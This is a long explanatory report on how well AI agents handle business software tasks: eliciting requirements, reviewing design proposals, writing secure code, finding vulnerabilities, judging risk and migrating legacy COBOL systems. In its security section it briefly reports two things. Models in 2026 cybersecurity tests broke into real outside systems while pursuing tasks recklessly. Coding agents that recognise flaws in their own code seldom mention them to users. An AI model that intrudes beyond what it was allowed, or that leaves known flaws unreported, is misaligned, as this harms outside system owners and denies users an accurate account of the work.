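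That simulated user had every answer ready in writing, but a client who has never thought about the details is harder to interview. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 website projects. GPT-5.1 played a client who opens with a rough request and reveals the other requirements only when asked about them. The researchers compared it with real users in 33 interviews and found substantial agreement about what it revealed and when. Of the seven models tested as interviewers, the best uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. The models did moderately well on what a site should contain and how it should respond to visitors, but discovered almost nothing about the client's preferred visual style. Step-by-step reasoning made the interviews shorter without reliably uncovering more.

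An interview may be a poor way to learn what style a client wants, because few clients can describe it, though most can say which of three pages they prefer. The benchmark allows only conversation, so it leaves out the quick prototypes that Brooks recommended.

Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, survey research on AI and requirements, and mention an experiment in which AI interviewers of simulated clients made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers. They still think models have a particular problem with tacit knowledge. Models answer questions less accurately when few documents in their training data cover the subject, and no document covers what people have never written down. This is a good reason not to trust a model's guesses about a particular shop. But a newly hired analyst doesn't know anything about the shop either,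 and finds out by asking. The model's problem is therefore a lack of access to information, which a good enough interviewer could often overcome.

At present, AI may be more useful for analysing interviews that people have already conducted. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) reports preliminary results from industry for a system that reads interview transcripts. The system extracted the requirements that clients had stated with an F1 score of 84.4%, which combines how many it found with how many of its findings were right. It also inferred needs that clients had only implied when describing how they work, and experts thought that 75% of these offered useful automation or would save time. Suggesting something useful is easier than working out what the client needs most, but extracting and inferring requirements is still a large part of what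 an analyst does after a meeting.

Other researchers are trying to improve the questions models ask. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) notes that models left to chat freely tend to ask generic questions early on, and combines the models with structured knowledge drawn from interviewing experience.

There is little evidence about AI interviewing real clients. In February 2026, Jin and colleagues knew of only one closely related earlier study of AI conducting such interviews over many turns, and it used students and covered two projects. According to Breaux and Singhal, studies of AI-generated specifications usually don't examine what people then build from them. These tests also leave out much of what a product manager does over months, such as deciding which of two important customers to disappoint.

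### Judging a design before anyone builds it

A request can be clear and detailed but still wrong. *Specification-level reasoning* means judging and improving a specification itself, rather than writing code that meets it. Hamblin and colleagues built SLR-Eval to measure it, using 58 design proposals from seven open-source projects. The projects are the Linux kernel, the programming languages Python and Rust, React (for building user interfaces), Kubernetes (for running programs across many machines), and TVM and vLLM (for running AI models efficiently).

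In these projects, an author publishes a proposal and experts criticise it in public before the project accepts it. The researchers had three language models extract the flaws the experts raised and the changes they settled on, and two people checked every item. This produced 1,726 criteria, 904 about flaws and 822 about changes. An agent receives the original proposal, the code as it stood at the time and, for most projects, earlier discussions. It has no internet access and no time limit, and must list the flaws it finds with a remedy for each. The researchers tested 23 agents, counting each effort level of the same model as a separate agent.

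One of the Kubernetes proposals shows what the task involves. Kubernetes places work on machines in units called pods, and some jobs are useful only if all their pods run at the same time. Suppose two such jobs each need four graphics processors, and only four are available. If Kubernetes places pods one at a time, each job may get two processors and then wait for the two that the other job is holding. Neither can start, which is called a *deadlock*. *Gang scheduling* prevents this by placing all of a job's pods or none of them, so one job gets all four processors and the other waits without holding any.

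A 2025 proposal to add gang scheduling promised that these deadlocks would not occur. The experts who reviewed it found many flaws, including these three:

- The proposed mechanism still placed pods one at a time and held them until the rest of the group was ready, so two jobs could still each take half the processors. The experts accepted this for the first trial release, but required the next one to find places for the whole group together.
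- Each application could choose how long to hold processors while it waited for more. Users would find this hard to set, and one job could keep processors from everybody else. The experts removed the setting.
- An application could contain several groups of pods, but the proposal didn't define whether one group could run if another couldn't. The experts decided that it could, and that pods which need each other must belong to the same group.

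Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the best agent overall, found the problem with placing pods one at a time but left the fix to an unspecified later release. Like the experts, it recommended removing the waiting time, but only because the proposal described it incompletely. It missed the danger that one job could monopolise the processors, and it did not address whether one group could run without another. Most of what it missed concerned people: how users would cope with a setting, and what an application's owner would want if only half of the application could start.

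The scoring gives more weight to the points that matter most. A criterion counts 1 if the agent meets it, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the agent contradicts what the experts decided. Related criteria form a group, in which each has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. In one example from the paper, a group has three criteria with weights of 2, 1 and 3, and an agent meets the first and the last:

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / (2 + 1 + 3) = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

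If the agent had contradicted the experts on the middle criterion, the group would have scored 4/6, or about 0.667. The same calculation combines the groups into a score for the whole proposal, which was 0.525 for Opus 5.5 on gang scheduling. Advice that matches none of the criteria doesn't affect the score, because it might be a good idea that the experts didn't have.

Across all 58 proposals, Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 0.447, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came next with 0.420. Every agent missed the same 35.6% of the criteria. The agents were better at criticising what a proposal contained than at noticing what it lacked. Omissions made up 58% of the flaws, and on average the agents found only 22.8% of them, the lowest rate for any type of flaw. By subject, they did worst on scope, rationale and design decisions, where they found 11.1% of the flaws. They did best on contained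 technical checks. For example, Opus 5.5 found 65% of the flaws involving backward compatibility (whether a change would break software that people already use). Even when the agents correctly identified a flaw, they met only 47% of the criteria for the remedy.

### How far short of an expert is 0.447?

The top mark in SLR-Eval represents the pooled judgement of about 15 reviewers, so a single expert would also fall short of it. The best agent's score therefore doesn't mean that it is less than half as good as an expert. SLR-Eval doesn't include a score for one expert working alone, so its results don't show whether the agents are worse than an individual reviewer.

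The grading was also a little harsh. Language models decided which criteria each agent had met, and Hamblin and colleagues compared a sample of 852 decisions with those of two human graders. The models counted 22.4% of the criteria as met, while the people counted 27.7% and 32.3%. However, the agents' models may have been trained on some of the answers, because the proposals date from 2014 to 2025 and the discussions are public.

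Some criteria record a choice that could reasonably have gone the other way. For example, the Kubernetes experts could have kept the waiting time and set a maximum, but an agent that recommended this would get no credit for its remedy. An agent shows a lack of ability if it fails to look for maintainers' preferences that are in the project's records. But if the maintainers made up their minds during the discussion, the agent could not have found the answer by reading. This probably matters most for scope, rationale and design decisions, where the agents did worst.

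The agents made little use of the records they had. They spent between 36% and 65% of their tool calls inspecting code, and only 6% to 16% on earlier proposals and discussions. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that reading more past discussions would help. It might, but the agents had none to read for Linux, and their average score there was as high as on any other project.

SLR-Eval's main weakness as a guide for businesses is its subject matter. The proposals are technical documents about schedulers, programming languages and interfaces, and nobody involved had to consider prices or win customers. The projects also eventually accepted all 58 proposals, so no agent had to recognise that something shouldn't be built. At the kitchenware shop, an analyst's most valuable advice about the refund button could be not to build it.

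### Do more effort and newer models help?

More computing effort helps some models. Opus 5.5's score nearly doubled, from 0.235 at medium effort to 0.447 at maximum effort, while its cost per proposal rose about fifteenfold, from $0.32 to $4.89. That is still very little compared with the cost of several senior engineers' time. Fable 5.1 rose from 0.250 at medium effort to 0.420 at the highest setting tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra levelled off at about 0.30, while Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly lower with more effort, partly because they contradicted the experts more often.

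Any comparison between older and newer models therefore has to keep effort the same. Hamblin and colleagues ran three pairs of successive models at medium effort. The table also gives the number of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

| Older and newer model | Score | Tokens per proposal | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 | 0.238, then 0.250 | 319,000, then 289,000 | $1.68, then $1.52 |
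| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Sol | 0.206, then 0.135 | 817,000, then 424,000 | $0.82, then $0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-6 Luna | 0.106, then 0.081 | 435,000, then 221,000 | $0.027, then $0.006 |

The newer model was barely better in one pair and worse in two, whereas scores on coding benchmarks have risen rapidly. But the "medium" effort setting doesn't fix the amount of computing a model does. Both of the newer OpenAI models used about half as many tokens as their predecessors and cost less than a third as much. The GPT-6 range also includes Astra, a more expensive model that scored 0.247 at medium effort, above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have made Sol and Luna cheaper and left the difficult work to Astra.

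Three pairs are too few to establish a trend in any case. The benchmark's first version, published in May 2026 under the name SpecBench, covered only five projects, limited how many flaws agents could list, and tested whether they could find flaws but not whether they could fix them. Its top score of 44.4%, for GPT-5.4, therefore can't be compared directly with the later 0.447.

The effect of extra computing is more informative. For Anthropic's models, it was still helping at the highest effort settings tested. If specification-level reasoning required something that today's models entirely lacked, the gains should have stopped early on. This is a reason to expect further progress on the parts of the task that depend on ability, though it doesn't indicate how long that would take.

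### What engineers keep for themselves

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 staff and interviews with 53 of them. Staff reported their smallest productivity gains in design and planning, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks whose results were easy to check, and generally kept for themselves the decisions that needed organisational context or "taste".

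The interviews suggest several reasons why engineers keep those decisions. One engineer described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacked access to so much of what the engineer knew about the team's codebase that explaining it would take longer than doing the job. When a decision is a matter of taste, the reason is harder to identify, because an engineer may keep a design decision after finding that Claude makes it badly, or simply because the engineer wants to make it. One admitted that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it.

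The low gains in design may therefore partly reflect how little of it people handed over. The category was also broad. In the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, "High level design/planning" is one of eleven types of work and could cover both choosing a database and deciding what to build.

Many of the interviewees called the boundary a "moving target", and usage data supports them. In six months, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of staff's Claude Code use. The best models available to them were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. The survey therefore helps explain why people chose not to delegate some work in 2025, but it is weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

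*The Specification Paradox* makes the stronger claim that the better AI becomes at generating software, the more that software depends on correct and complete specifications produced by people. Part of this is convincing. If the shop's specification leaves out gift cards, an agent may write code, tests and documentation that all leave them out, and the tests will pass. A programmer working by hand might have asked about them. The paper uses the term *specification overfitting* for software that satisfies the written specification but not the need behind it.

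The evidence suggests that models can do some of the work of specifying what a business needs, but not yet reliably enough to do it alone. The paper goes further and concludes that people have to write the specifications, because language models do not independently negotiate requirements, infer an organisation's implicit objectives or resolve conflicts between stakeholders. It presents no new data to support this. It does cite an experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy at a regulatory compliance task rose from about 41% to 81% when the model saw whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. This shows that context matters, but the context could come from a person, an archive or the agent's own questions. The system that read interview transcripts did infer unstated needs, and experts found three-quarters of its inferences useful.

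Resolving conflicts differs from the other two tasks because better inference may not be enough. Suppose the shop's manager wants fewer emails and its owner wants fewer refunds. An agent could discover the disagreement, estimate what each policy would cost and suggest a compromise. But the specification still has to favour somebody, and the agent has no authority to decide whom unless the owner grants it.

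## Can AI systems judge security?

Before the kitchenware shop can safely pay refunds through its website, somebody has to write the code without adding vulnerabilities, look for vulnerabilities in the systems it connects to, and decide how much fraud the shop will tolerate. AI systems are better at some of these tasks than others. They can find flaws that people have missed for years, yet when they write new code they often introduce flaws they could recognise if asked. They can also help decide which risks to accept, but that decision often depends on information that isn't in the code.

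### Writing secure code

Code can pass all its ordinary tests and still be insecure, because those tests check what happens when people use it as intended. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, give an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent wrote a password-checking function that gave the right answers but replied immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check that takes as long as a real one. Without it, an attacker can time the replies to work out which usernames exist.

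The task comes from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human developer had written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and asked agents to write it again, with a general reminder about security but no mention of the vulnerability. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it had the original vulnerability. The agent that solved the most tasks used Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote working code for 57% of all the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

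The security company Endor Labs runs newer agents on tasks from SusVibes. It tells them to follow good security practice, and gives no credit when it finds that an agent copied or remembered the published fix. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports these results:

| Agent and model | Working code | Working and secure code | Secure share of working code |
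|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Agents are getting better at writing secure code. About 21% of the Sonnet 4 agent's working solutions were secure in the original experiments, compared with just over 40% for the best agents in September 2026, although Endor Labs scores the tasks differently. The top score for code that was both working and secure on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24% in April 2026 and rose by more than 13 points in under five months.

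Haynes describes the rise in the last column, from roughly 30% to roughly 42%, as a step change. That is true when comparing Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 overall because it completes more tasks, but its working code is no more likely to be secure.

The ranking also depends on whether Endor Labs counts remembered fixes. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Opus 5 would lead with 46.4% to Fable 5.1's 41.3% if they counted. Leaving them out makes sense for predicting how agents will do on a company's private code, since agents can't remember a fix that nobody has published, such as one for the kitchenware shop's refund function.

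Some of Fable 5.1's successes involved difficult reasoning. One task concerned a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The vulnerable version did this before converting unusual characters into ordinary ones, so the conversion could turn harmless-looking text back into a working script. Fable 5.1 rewrote the roughly 300-line function to do the conversion first. It also removed some invisible characters that the developers' fix had left in. Compagna found no sign that the model had looked up or remembered the published fix.

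Agents do worse when their instructions don't mention security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages, with three tasks for each vulnerability: filling in missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The specifications described only what the code should do. Six agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best, using Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. It succeeded on all three tasks for 12% of the vulnerabilities, so avoiding a flaw once was poor evidence that it would avoid the same flaw again.

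In one of these tasks, Kimi K3 had to write code to import files that users upload. It ran 33 checks on its work and fixed a problem with corrupt files. But it read the files with a standard function that lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the server creates, which an attacker can exploit. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the function.

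The researchers chose features that had already caused security problems, and Wu and colleagues favoured those with complicated fixes, so none of these percentages estimates how often AI-written code is insecure in general. The scores also don't show that agents are worse than people. On SusVibes, the human developers' original versions would score zero, because the benchmark includes only features that they implemented insecurely.

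Some evidence comes from direct comparisons with people, but these involved early tools. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a study that gave the coding assistant Copilot tasks in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot was more likely to repeat the developers' mistake than to write the corrected version, although people would have repeated it more consistently. In another study, people with an AI assistant produced significantly less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to trust its security.

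### Do reminders and automated review help?

Asking a model for secure code can make a large difference. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence request for it to every task, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and their code worked about as often as before. A fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only 1.1 points. The first three could evidently avoid many security flaws but did so only when asked. Even with the request, every model failed to produce secure working code for most of the tasks.

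More detailed instructions don't always work better. Zhao and colleagues told the Sonnet 4 agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid in each task. The share of its code that was both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share that worked fell slightly.

BaxBench, another benchmark, shows why it matters to count both effects. Models write the server side of a web application, which is then attacked. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the attacks succeed against about half of the working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports newer results for three setups of 28 tasks each. With no reminder, between 65% and 75% of the working programs resisted every attack. A reminder written to match the benchmark's tests raised this to between 83% and 86%, but fewer programs worked. The number that were both working and secure therefore hardly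 changed, going from 17 to 18 in one setup, 16 to 15 in another and 18 to 16 in the third. Giving the models detailed security requirements instead produced 23, 20 and 15 working and secure programs, which is better than no reminder in two setups and worse in one. With so few tasks, differences of one or two programs mean little.

Insecure code already in a project can also make an agent's new code less secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern, such as checking that data would fit in the memory set aside for it, or an insecure one. The share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower in the insecure version, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it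 fell from 91% to 42%.

When the researchers asked the agents to explain their flawed solutions, the agents attributed about three-quarters of them to following existing code. This experiment shows that following a company's conventions can be a mistake, although Goedecke complained that agents don't know those conventions well enough. If the kitchenware shop's order page doesn't check who is asking, an agent may write a refund function that doesn't check either. A general security reminder, or a warning not to copy bugs, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The effect was much smaller, at about 3 points, when agents wrote a new web application next to insecure ones that they didn't need to read.

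Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents whether the flawed code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 75.8%. But they rarely mentioned it unasked. Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

An automatic review after every task therefore looks like an easy improvement. If an agent leaves flaws in 50 out of 100 functions, a review that finds 70% of them and leads to correct repairs would reduce the number to 15. That may be optimistic, because the researchers didn't ask the agents to repair the flaws. They also tested the agents only on flawed code, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms about secure code.

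A second model might catch some of what the first one misses. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. No model succeeded at the remaining 56%. A company would also get the full benefit of using all six models only if it could tell which version was secure.

Haynes makes a similar point about cost. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions for $672, of which 67 were secure, and someone has to identify those. Having engineers check all 156 would cost $7,800 at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour. The half hour is an assumption, and Endor Labs benefits from this conclusion because it sells security tools. Automated review should reduce the cost, but at the detection rates Sun and colleagues found, it would still miss a substantial share of the flaws.

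### Security flaws in everyday use

Benchmarks concentrate on dangerous features, so they don't show how many vulnerabilities agents add in everyday work. The best available data on this comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026 its dataset covered almost 18,000 agent sessions in more than 700 public code projects and recorded whether the agent or the developer wrote each line. The researchers used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, to count the possible vulnerabilities that each change added.

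When an agent wrote at least 99% of the code, the changes added 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.12 when people wrote all of the code, and 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. The agent rate was roughly 3.8 times the human-only rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of nine times comes from the first release of the data in April. The dataset has since more than tripled and now includes a wider mix of agents, so the fall from nine to 3.8 doesn't show that agents have become safer.

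The newer figure also doesn't show that agents cause all of the extra vulnerabilities. The developers all chose to install a logging tool and share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. They also choose which work to give to an agent. If they tend to hand over web pages and write the internal calculations themselves, the agent's code will contain more vulnerabilities partly because web pages are more prone to them. Semgrep can also flag harmless code, and it misses flaws that don't match a known pattern.

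Baumann and colleagues call the 99% category "vibe coding", but they define it by who wrote the code, not by whether anyone read it. A careful engineer who directs an agent and checks every line would also qualify. Users in these sessions corrected or rejected the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts, about as often as other users did. The rate for code that nobody reads could therefore be higher than 0.47.

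The low rate for shared work is mildly encouraging, since it is close to the rate for people alone. Developers who write part of the code may also notice problems in the rest, or they may just share the work on projects they care about more. But this safer way of working is becoming less common. Agents wrote almost everything in over 50% of sessions in recent months, up from under 20% in February.

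### Finding vulnerabilities in existing code

Models can more easily tell whether they have found a vulnerability than whether they have avoided all of them. They can often try an attack on a copy of the program, and if the program crashes or reveals data that it should protect, the vulnerability is real. This clear signal also makes it easier to train models to find vulnerabilities, for the same reason that they have improved so quickly at coding.

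*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the model Claude Mythos Preview found *zero-days* (vulnerabilities that a program's developers don't yet know about) in decades-old code. People had had many years to find these flaws, so this is strong evidence that models can find some that people miss, but much weaker evidence that a model would find most of the flaws in any particular program.

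Measuring that requires both a model's *recall*, the share of real vulnerabilities it finds, and its *precision*, the share of its reports that are correct. *DeepsecBench*, a benchmark from the web hosting company Vercel, combines the two into a single score for finding vulnerabilities in application code. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the results Vercel published at the launch, with a score of 35.58. Its run took 3 hours and 39 minutes and cost $55.98, which is cheap compared with a professional security review, but with that score it could have missed many flaws and raised many false alarms.

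Precision matters because serious vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose the shop's systems contain 2,000 functions, ten of which have a serious flaw. A model that finds seven of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other functions will produce about 47 reports. Only seven of these, or 15%, describe real flaws. Somebody has to sort through all 47, and three flaws remain undetected.

Models can do part of the sorting by attempting the attacks they describe. But whether some reports describe a real flaw depends on what the business intended. For example, an agent may report that anyone can see how many of each pan the warehouse has left. This isn't a flaw if the shop shows the numbers on purpose to encourage people to buy, but the owner may want to hide them if a competitor is using them to estimate the shop's sales. An attack on a copy of the website would succeed in both cases, so it couldn't show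 whether the report describes a flaw.

Attackers can use the same models. Vercel argues that defenders have a clear advantage because they know their own codebase. That is probably right for private code, provided the defenders look for flaws. The argument is weaker for open-source code, which attackers can read too. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so faster discovery helps defenders only if they can also sort and fix what the models find.

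Finding a way into a system is also a different skill from judging whether to use it. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from several AI companies broke into real outside systems. Anthropic concluded that September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its own models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

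### Deciding which risks are acceptable

A developer can't always tell whether code is secure without a threat model, because the answer depends on which risks the business accepts. This is especially true of business-logic flaws, where the code works as written but permits something the business would forbid.

Suppose an agent writes the endpoint (an address on the shop's server) that accepts requests from the refund button. The endpoint checks that the customer has logged in and owns the order, then tells the payment company to send the requested amount. The web page normally fills in that amount, but a customer with a little technical knowledge can change it, so someone who paid £40 for a pan could request £400 and receive it.

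A program such as Semgrep would probably find nothing wrong, because no line matches a known dangerous pattern. But a capable agent could infer the problem, because the order record contains the amount paid, the endpoint never compares it with the amount requested, and a refund normally doesn't exceed what the customer paid. If *p* is the amount paid, *q* the amount already refunded and *r* the new request, the agent could add the rule that *r* ≤ *p* − *q*. Without subtracting *q*, the rule would let the customer claim £40 twice. The agent might also notice that two requests sent at the same moment could both pass the check before the server records either. An agent needs only the code and general knowledge to find these problems, so if it misses them, the cause is its limited ability.

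However, the rule might be wrong for this shop. Staff sometimes also refund return postage, or add £10 as an apology when a pan arrives dented. An agent that enforced the rule would block these payments. If the staff handbook explains the practice, the agent only needs access to it. If nobody has decided how generous staff can be, or who must approve a refund above the purchase price, the owner has to do so.

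Agents do badly when security depends on a policy that nobody has told them. Wu and colleagues sorted their vulnerabilities into eight groups. The six models did best at avoiding errors in how a program uses memory, where 34.3% of their attempts were both working and secure. A programmer can prevent these errors without knowing anything about the business. The models did worst at deciding which data to withhold, with one success in 144 attempts. They did almost as badly at deciding which addresses a server should refuse to contact on a user's behalf, with three successes in 126. A general reminder to be secure helped a lot elsewhere, but both of these groups stayed near the bottom.

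Lack of ability only partly explains these results. If the specification leaves out which data is private, an agent may have no way to know, and a reminder to be careful doesn't supply the missing information. The researchers had also switched off the tools that agents use to ask questions, although agents seldom use them in practice. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Some of the missing policies were also fairly predictable. Few businesses want strangers to make their server fetch pages from the internal network, so a careful developer would block this without asking.

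An agent can sometimes work out a policy from the rest of the program. Compagna describes a task involving Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Its old code let anyone on the network read an error log that could contain sensitive information, and Fable 5.1 had to write that feature again. The agent read how the program handled logins, noticed that the obvious way of serving the file would bypass them, and wrote a version that required a login. No other agent Endor Labs had tested managed this. The program already required people to log in elsewhere, so the agent only had to recognise that the same policy applied to the log.

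Zhao and colleagues tested something closer to threat modelling. Before writing each feature, the Sonnet 4 agent chose from a list the types of weakness it thought might arise. It named seven per task on average. The benchmark's answer usually contained only one, yet the agent still missed more than a third of the right answers. Its score for working and secure code rose slightly, from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share of its code that worked fell from 57% to 50%. A list of seven possible weaknesses, with about one in ten correct, is little help in deciding where to spend effort. But some of the agent's other suggestions may have been reasonable, because the benchmark counted only the flaw that had occurred. The model is also well over a year old, and the experiment covered only one part of a threat model, because nobody asked the agent who might attack or what losses the owner would accept.

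When nobody states a policy, the developers of the underlying software often end up deciding it. Ong and Vikati asked Claude Code and Codex to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, but didn't specify the security settings. After running 33 attacks on the results, they concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework, the ready-made code on which each application was built. The study covered only 12 sessions and used models from early 2026. Relying on a framework is sensible for common dangers such as stolen passwords, because its developers have thought about them for years. But a framework doesn't include rules specific to one business, such as how much a kitchenware shop should refund for a dented pan.

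A business can reduce the problem by writing its rules down. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a report of 73% fewer security defects when the AI had to follow a set of machine-readable security rules. Those rules came from lists of common weaknesses and from regulations, so the figure is weak evidence about business-logic flaws. The shop could add its refund policy to such a set of rules, which would give agents the information they lacked, but people would first have to agree on the policy.

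Some risks remain even when the rules are clear. For example, the shop has to decide whether to pay refunds before the pans come back. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent and the average pan costs £40. Paying early then loses 80p per refund on average. If waiting would drive away 5% of customers, each worth £30 in future profit, it would cost £1.50 per refund, so the shop should pay early unless the fraud rate rises above 3.75%. An agent could estimate these numbers from the shop's records and update them more often than the owner would. But the owner might hate being cheated enough to accept the higher cost of waiting, or might have too little cash to survive a month of unusually heavy fraud. The owner could let an agent set the policy as long as losses stayed below a monthly limit, but would still have to choose the limit.

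## Can AI systems change and replace old systems that a business depends on?

Suppose the kitchenware shop decides to replace its twenty-year-old accounting package, which accepts refunds only as negative invoices in a nightly file. The shop has few new requirements to work out, because the new package should mostly do what the old one does. A developer who wonders how the old package treats a certain invoice can run it and see. Migration, which means moving a system to a new language or platform, should therefore suit agents unusually well. Agents have rewritten one very large program in under two weeks, with thorough tests to check their work. But few legacy systems have such tests, and without them agents have often left out rules that businesses rely on.

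### Why old systems are hard to change

The code of an old system is often the only record of the rules it follows. A line in a shop's software might hold back supplier payments above £5,000 until the next month, because a previous owner asked for this when cash was short. If nobody remembers the request, a developer who leaves the line out of the new system may not learn why it mattered until the shop overdraws its account.

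Old systems also have connections that nobody has documented. The warehouse program might read the nightly file too, to put returned pans back into stock. People may even depend on behaviour that nobody planned. If the file happens to list invoices in date order, the accountant may have built a spreadsheet that works only if they are in that order. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "broken-as-usual" for behaviour that doesn't meet a product's original definition but has become part of the product over time.

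Many of the people who could explain these old systems have left. The best-known case is COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* reports that the developers who built COBOL systems have largely retired, the documentation has not kept up with decades of changes, and universities barely teach the language. 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that nearly 40% of the world's banks still rely on COBOL. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running.

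An agent can read the £5,000 rule in the code, so if it misses the rule, it isn't capable enough. The code can't tell it about the accountant's spreadsheet, so even a more capable agent would need access to information from elsewhere. The owner has to decide whether to keep the rule now that the shop has plenty of cash.

### The steps of a migration

A careful migration starts with a map of which programs exist, which ones call each other, and which files and databases they use. Agents are good at making this map because most of the information needed is in the code. In *Migrating from COBOL with AI*, Kordick describes a system of agents that traces chains of calls through COBOL files, developed with Bankdata, which has 17 million lines of COBOL. In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026) reports that Royal Bank of Canada used an IBM assistant to map its core applications, and that a social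 insurance agency cut the time it took to find superfluous COBOL code from about eight hours to half an hour. Thomas is an IBM executive, but the claims are modest. A map made from the code still omits uses outside it, such as an accountant's spreadsheet that reads a nightly file, unless someone also checks who opens that file.

The next job is to recover the rules by writing down in plain language what the code does. Kalmantic Labs' *LegacyCodeBench* tests this on 200 real COBOL programs. It extracts the claims a model makes about a program's behaviour and checks them by running the program (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026). The five systems tested scored between 86% and 92%, and scores fell by at most nine points from the simplest programs to the most complex. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 90%, so models were already good at describing single programs. But an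 accurate description of the £5,000 rule doesn't explain why the rule exists or whether anyone still needs it.

Developers then run the old system on many inputs, save the outputs, and test that the new system produces the same ones. It is hard to find inputs that reach the rarely used parts of the code. Ferenczi and colleagues at American Express tried to automate this testing for COBOL programs that a non-AI translator had converted to Java. Their system runs both versions with simulated files and databases, and uses six search methods to look for inputs that reach new branches (alternative paths through a program). When the search gets stuck, an AI agent proposes the same small change to both programs to open the blocked path. If the two versions then behave differently, the agent can propose a repair to the translator.

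On a realistic program of 4,114 lines, this method produced 166 tests without human help and covered 397 of 432 branches (91.9%). The final Java version matched the COBOL in every test. This is good evidence that agents can help create tests where none exist. However, the researchers tried only three programs, and the tests missed 35 branches of the largest one. They don't claim that the tests are enough to approve a migration.

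Agents save the most typing when translating code, though they don't have to do all of the translation. GFT's *Modernizing Core Banking with Generative AI* (2026) describes an international bank that used conventional conversion tools to turn its COBOL into Java and generative AI to speed up the surrounding work. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compared a fixed sequence of translating, checking and testing with a setup in which the model chose what to do next. The fixed sequence was more consistent and cheaper, and its translations were just as good.

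Before relying on the new system, a business usually runs it beside the old one on the same real transactions and investigates every difference. This can reveal problems the recorded tests missed, such as an error in a calculation that runs only at the end of the tax year. Agents can sort through the differences and trace their causes, but somebody has to decide which system is right when the old one looks wrong.

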